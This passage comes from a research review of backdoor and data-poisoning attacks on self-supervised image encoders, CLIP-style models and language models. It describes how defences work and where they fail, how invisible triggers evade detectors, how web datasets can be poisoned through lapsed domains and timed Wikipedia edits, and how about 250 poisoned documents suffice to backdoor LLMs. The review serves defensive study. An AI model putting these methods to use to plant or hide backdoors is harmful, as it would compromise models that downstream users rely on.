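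If the defender can clean the data, these defences also leave little reason to switch to MAE for safety, though it had resisted the 2021 attack. Tejankar and colleagues compared a poisoned MAE encoder with a poisoned MoCo v3 encoder defended by both methods, retraining each on the labelled images. With 1% of the labels, MoCo v3 was more accurate (78.2% against 65.7%) and had fewer false positives (17 against 98). With 10% of the labels, the accuracies were almost equal, but MAE had 40 false positives and MoCo v3 had 11.

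### A single image at test time

Once a classifier is in use, the defender may have to handle each image as it arrives. Subramanya and colleagues (2022) proposed finding the region that most influences the prediction, covering it with a black square and classifying the image again. If the region was the trigger, the classifier should now predict the original label. The published version of the paper, *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2024), has the same main results and adds more attacks and networks.

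The team planted backdoors with 600 hidden-trigger poisons, or 0.05% of ImageNet, retraining only the last layer. The attack succeeded on 61.4% of triggered images with ViT-Base and 34.8% with ResNet50, a convolutional network, the older design that builds up its output from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Blocking cut the rate to 16.4% for ViT-Base but not for ResNet50, where it was 37.2%, a small rise that is probably noise. Blocking also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about ten points for ResNet50 and two for ViT-Base.

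The transformers did better because their heat maps highlighted the trigger. The overlap between the blocked area and the trigger, where 1 is perfect, was 0.47 for ViT-Base and only 0.04 for ResNet50, according to the supplement to *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*. Three heat-map methods all failed on ResNet-18, and the supplement attributes the failure to the architecture.

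That conclusion seems too broad. PatchSearch also relies on Grad-CAM, and with a ResNet-18 encoder trained with BYOL, nearly all of its 20 top-ranked images were poisoned. The results probably differ because the PatchSearch encoders were trained on images containing the trigger, while the hidden-trigger attack's poisoned images never show it. Subramanya and colleagues themselves cite earlier work in which heat maps found BadNets triggers in convolutional networks.

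Attention, which a transformer uses to weigh the patches of an image against one another, may also make the attack easier. When the team replaced it with a simpler layer in a small transformer, the average success rate of three attacks fell from 50.9% to 37.4%, but accuracy on clean images also fell by more than five points.

The defence takes two passes through the network per image and requires the defender to estimate the trigger's size. A rough estimate is enough, since blocks from 10 to 70 pixels wide all reduced the success of attacks using a 30-pixel trigger. Dropping the most influential patches from each image during training can strengthen the defence. For a ViT-Base model trained this way, attack success was 42% before blocking and 8% after.

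### Triggers without a patch

The group also tested blocking on two triggers that spread across the whole image. WaNet, which warps the image slightly, succeeded on 41.8% of images without a defence and 36.0% with blocking. Covering a random region instead reduced success to 39.6%, so blocking had lost most of its advantage over random covering. Against a faint cartoon pattern blended into the image, blocking lowered success from 86% to 65.2%.

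Li and colleagues showed that an attacker can also plant such a trigger in a self-supervised encoder through poisoned data alone. Their attack, CTRL, makes small changes to selected frequencies in an image's colour channels. The pattern is invisible to people and repeats across the image, so random cropping rarely removes it. When 1% of a reduced-resolution ImageNet-100 was poisoned, CTRL succeeded on 20% to 39% of triggered images, depending on the training method. The group's 2021 attack succeeded on 6% to 10% in the same tests. On CIFAR-10, CTRL's success rate was 62% to 85%.

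Several existing defences did badly against CTRL. Activation clustering, which looks for a separate group of poisoned images within a class, failed to pick out the target class even when Li and colleagues supplied the labels. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in every trial. SCAn, which looks for statistical anomalies in representations, detected 28% of CTRL's triggered images, compared with 97% of images with a patch trigger in a network trained with labels.

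The invisible trigger accounts for only about half of that gap. In a network trained with labels, SCAn still caught 63% of images with CTRL's trigger. The rest of the drop came with self-supervised training, which, according to Li and colleagues, mixes the representations of triggered images with those of the target class, so the detector has difficulty separating them. Adding noise to the training images worked better. At a strength of 25 levels out of 255, it reduced CTRL's success to 16% and lowered accuracy by about two points. At 16 levels, CTRL's success was still high, and a defender would not know in advance how much noise to use.

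Li and colleagues did not test PatchSearch against CTRL, but its design suggests it would struggle. A square cut from a CTRL image contains only a piece of the trigger, and there is no reason Grad-CAM would highlight one piece over another. This is a serious gap because CTRL's attacker only supplies images, as does the attacker PatchSearch was built to stop.

Other invisible attacks require control of the encoder's training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (CVPR 2025) that many invisible triggers fail on encoders because they resemble the colour changes that self-supervised training teaches an encoder to ignore. WaNet's warping, for instance, succeeded only 11% of the time on average. Their own attack, INACTIVE, learns a faint trigger that differs from those changes, and succeeded 99% of the time.

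They then tried three newer defences that can work on encoders:

- Beatrix, which looks for abnormal features, caught 499 of 500 triggered images from an earlier attack with a visible patch, but none of 500 from INACTIVE on CIFAR-10.
- DECREE reconstructs a possible trigger and flags the encoder if the trigger is small enough. It missed all six INACTIVE encoders.
- ASSET, which tries to make poisoned and clean images behave differently during training, found 7% of the poisoned ones. Zhang and colleagues ran this test at a poison rate of 100%, however, which is far from the conditions of web poisoning.

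Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026) go further in *DSBA*, generating a different trigger for every image while keeping the features of triggered images close to those of clean ones. They report that the attack withstands mainstream defences. It would also undermine the central step of PatchSearch, since a pattern made for one image may not affect another. But a victim of DSBA or INACTIVE receives a finished encoder from the attacker, and so has no poisoned dataset to search with PatchSearch. Kolouri and colleagues designed their litmus patterns for victims in this position, but trained them only on small square triggers.

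## Evidence from web-scale data and use in supply-chain risk work

The group added the poisoned images to standard research datasets itself, so its experiments do not show whether an outsider could get images into a real dataset collected from the web, or how many an attack would need. Other researchers have studied both questions, mostly with models that learn from captioned images or from text.

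### Captioned images

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked models built like CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on web images and their captions. These models have separate encoders for images and text, and training gives an image and its caption similar representations. To classify a photograph, a user can write a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and pick the caption whose representation is closest to the photograph's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled images.

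The simpler of Carlini and Terzis's two attacks makes a model misclassify one particular photograph, without any trigger. The attacker adds copies of the photograph to the training set with captions that describe something else, such as a basketball. In tests on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of three million captioned web images, adding three copies made the model choose the attacker's class, out of 1,000 classes, in 40% of trials.

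To plant a backdoor, the researchers pasted a small checkerboard onto many different photographs and gave each one a caption naming the target category. With 300 of these images, or 0.01% of the dataset, the attack succeeded 50% of the time. The poisoned models were not significantly less accurate on ordinary images.

That dose is a fiftieth of the 0.5% in the group's main experiment, and a fifth of the 0.05% at which the group's attack almost stopped working. The captions probably explain much of the difference. An attacker who writes the caption can link the checkerboard directly to a chosen meaning, much as a false label does in BadNets. The group's attacker supplies only images and has to rely on the encoder to associate the square with the dogs around it. The result strengthens the group's argument as it applies to models like CLIP, but it does not show that an encoder trained on images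 alone is as easy to poison.

How a model is used may also matter. The group always tested its encoders by training a downstream classifier on top of them. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work in zero-shot classification but fail in a classifier trained this way, and they did not determine why.

### Getting into the dataset

Carlini also led *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), which examined ten popular datasets. The owners of many such datasets publish a list of web addresses instead of the images, for reasons of cost, privacy and law, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose registration has lapsed, and anyone who buys such a domain can send later downloaders a different image from the one the dataset's owners saw. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list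 of 400 million captioned images. Another attack targets datasets made from periodic snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. The attacker edits a page just before the snapshot, so moderators have no time to undo the change.

Carlini and Terzis planted their backdoor by poisoning 0.01% of their training data. The same share of LAION-400M is 40,000 images, so an attack on a model like CLIP looks feasible. The group's attack is harder to judge at this scale, because 40,000 is far more images than the group poisoned, but 0.01% is a far lower rate than it used.

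The team notified the datasets' maintainers and changed the most popular download program so that it can check each file against a cryptographic hash, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) recommend the same check in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. The check stops an attacker from swapping an image after the list is published, but not the attacker in the group's papers, whose photograph already contains the trigger when the scraper first finds it.

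An attacker also can't use lapsed domains to poison a collection like SEER's, which Facebook took from its own platform. The evidence therefore supports the group's third premise, that anyone can publish images where scripts will collect them, much better for public lists of links than for a company's private sample.

### A share or a number?

Larger training datasets are safer from backdoors if the attacker has to poison a fixed share of the data, because that takes more examples, but size gives no protection if a fixed number of examples is enough.

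Carlini and Terzis kept 300 poisons and shrank the training set from three million images to 50,000, which raised the poison rate from 0.01% to 0.6%. The backdoor's strength hardly changed. With 75 poisons, it held steady up to a million images but weakened at two and three million. These results suggest that extra clean data makes little difference above some minimum number of poisons, but that the minimum may rise as the dataset grows.

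In this experiment they did not measure attack success, which would have taken too much computing time. They used a score based on how similar the encoder's representations of two images are:

z = (average similarity of two triggered images − average similarity of two ordinary images) ÷ variance of the similarity between ordinary images.

A high score means that triggered images end up close to one another, but not necessarily to the target category, as Dai and colleagues later found with self-supervised encoders. The steady score is therefore good evidence that the model still learns the trigger when the dataset is larger, but weaker evidence that the attack succeeds as often.

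The results of their attack on single photographs fit the idea of a fixed number of poisons less well. Fifteen poisons in another dataset, of 15 million images, succeeded 20% of the time. That was half the success rate of three poisons in three million images, even though the poison rate was the same and there were five times as many poisons. Carlini and Terzis conclude that the larger dataset "isn't much harder" to poison. Each figure comes from only 32 trained models, so part of the gap could be chance.

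The largest test so far used text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch on poisoned data. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and their training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In the main experiment, the backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team found the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model.

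In the main experiment, larger models were also trained on more text, so two effects may have cancelled out. More clean text dilutes the poison, but a larger model may learn a backdoor more easily. Carlini and Terzis saw this second effect in image models, where a model with one million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with five million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did. Souly and colleagues also varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data separately, in smaller experiments. Separating the two effects may not matter much to a defender, since developers usually increase the model and the dataset together. More important limits are that 13 billion parameters is small for a current language model and that producing gibberish is a simple behaviour.

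It is unclear how much of this applies to image encoders. A language model learns to predict the next token, so a document in which gibberish follows the trigger trains it to do exactly what the attacker wants. Ordinary text does not contain the trigger, so no amount of it trains the model to do the opposite. Ordinary photographs are just as unlikely to contain the attacker's square, which is some reason to expect that clean images would not erase an image backdoor either. But an unlabelled picture cannot specify an output, so the figure of 250 is no guide to how many pictures an attack on an encoder would take.

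The group's own comparison of ImageNet-100 with the full ImageNet is closer to this case, and it offers rough evidence that the share of poisoned images matters more than their number.

### Known cases

In 2023, Carlini's team knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. Two years later, Vassilev and colleagues described three real poisoning incidents, none of which resembles the group's scenario:

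- In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day, and the company took it offline.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, so that it would let other malicious messages through.
- Someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, which caused the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family.

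All three systems kept learning from new data after release, and the attackers exploited this. The incidents are therefore closer to the concern in *BrainWash* about updates than to a backdoor in an encoder's original training data.

Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process. This claim is hard to reconcile with the $60 estimate, or with their own remark that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that backdoors are rare, since a victim might never notice one.

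### Filtered training data

SEER was trained on a random sample of images, but Meta trained its more recent encoders on selected ones. For DINOv2 (2023), Meta removed duplicates and unsafe content from a collection of web images, then searched the remaining 1.2 billion for pictures that resembled those in established research datasets such as ImageNet. The final training set had 142 million images. For DINOv3 (2025), Meta used a program to group about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts by visual similarity and draw a balanced sample of about 1.7 billion. It then added other data.

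This weakens the argument in one respect, because both pipelines discard roughly nine images out of ten, and an attacker who posts pictures at random would have to post many more of them. But programs select the images, and none of the steps described here checks for triggers. A filter that searches for ImageNet-like pictures would probably keep a photo of a Rottweiler with a small square added, since the photo would still look mostly the same.

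Selection might even help the attacker. A pipeline that favours ImageNet's categories, or evens out the sizes of its image groups, probably makes Rottweilers more common than in a random sample, and so brings the training data closer to the conditions in the lab's experiments. This is an inference from how the pipelines work, and confirming it would require an experiment with poisoned images.

Removing duplicates offers little protection. Carlini and Terzis note that automatic cleaning exists to remove obvious noise and is "not intended to be a security mechanism". Their attack on a single photograph depends on repeated copies, but they say a little random noise added to each copy would get it past a check for exact duplicates. Their backdoor attack and the group's both use a different photograph for each poisoned example, so there are no duplicates to find.

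A filter designed to find poison would do better, but Vassilev and colleagues report that such filters work best when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks. If a few hundred images are enough to poison a collection of billions, these filters would be at their least effective. The taxonomy also reports a theoretical result that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without assuming something about the attack. For example, a square that appears only with Rottweilers is statistically much like a style of collar that appears only with them. PatchSearch avoids this problem only by assuming that the trigger is a small patch.

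### Who cites the papers, and for what

In an early citation of the 2021 self-supervised paper, Carlini and Terzis treat its attack as impractical. They cite it and another paper for the claim that earlier clean-label attacks needed to poison 1% of the training data on average. At the rates those attacks required, they write, an attacker would have to modify a million of CLIP's training images, which is "not realistic". They describe the earlier attacks as supervised, but the 2021 paper attacked self-supervised learning, and its main experiment poisoned 0.5% of the data. Their objection applies at either rate, unless the attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned images than on their share of the training data.

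NIST's 2025 taxonomy cites none of the group's first five papers, although NIST helped to fund all of them. Staff of the US and UK government institutes for AI safety and security co-wrote the taxonomy. It cites work by Turner, Tsipras and Madry on clean-label backdoors, and MNTD for tests that train a classifier to recognise backdoored models. It criticises the need to train thousands of example models for such tests, which the group's litmus patterns also require. It also says that most defences were designed for convolutional classifiers and fixed triggers. The group's defence for vision transformers and its PatchSearch experiments on transformer encoders would have been relevant as at least partial exceptions.

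The taxonomy nevertheless uses other sources to reach similar conclusions about supply-chain risk. It warns that an attacker can offer a poisoned model for others to build on, and that backdoors can survive both fine-tuning and additional safety training. It calls designing models that withstand such attacks "a critical open problem". In the meantime, it advises developers to treat a model as an untrusted component and limit the damage its outputs could do.

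*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey of the group's own field by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), cites two of the group's papers. Its lead author is Bilal Hussain Abbasi, not the Ali Abbasi of *BrainWash*. The survey cites the hidden-trigger paper for the claim that clean-label poisons make human inspection and simple filtering ineffective. The group's test of spectral signatures gives some support for the point about filtering, while the point about human inspection rests on how small the changes to the images are.

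The survey also cites *Universal Litmus Patterns* several times, not always accurately. It lists the method among ways to clean a dataset before training and describes it as flagging corrupted datasets, but the patterns test a trained network. It also includes the method among defences against blended and invisible triggers, but Kolouri and colleagues tested it only on small visible squares, so readers of the survey could expect it to catch backdoors that the original paper did not test.

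The survey leaves out the group's papers on self-supervised learning, vision transformers, PatchSearch and continual learning. It discusses backdoored encoders at length, but mainly through BadEncoder, an attack in which someone tampers with an encoder and then distributes it. Its practical advice on supply chains therefore focuses on signed model files and records of where a model came from. Those measures can show that nobody altered an encoder after its release, but they would not reveal a backdoor that the developer had unknowingly trained into it from scraped images, the concern Saha and colleagues raised in 2021.
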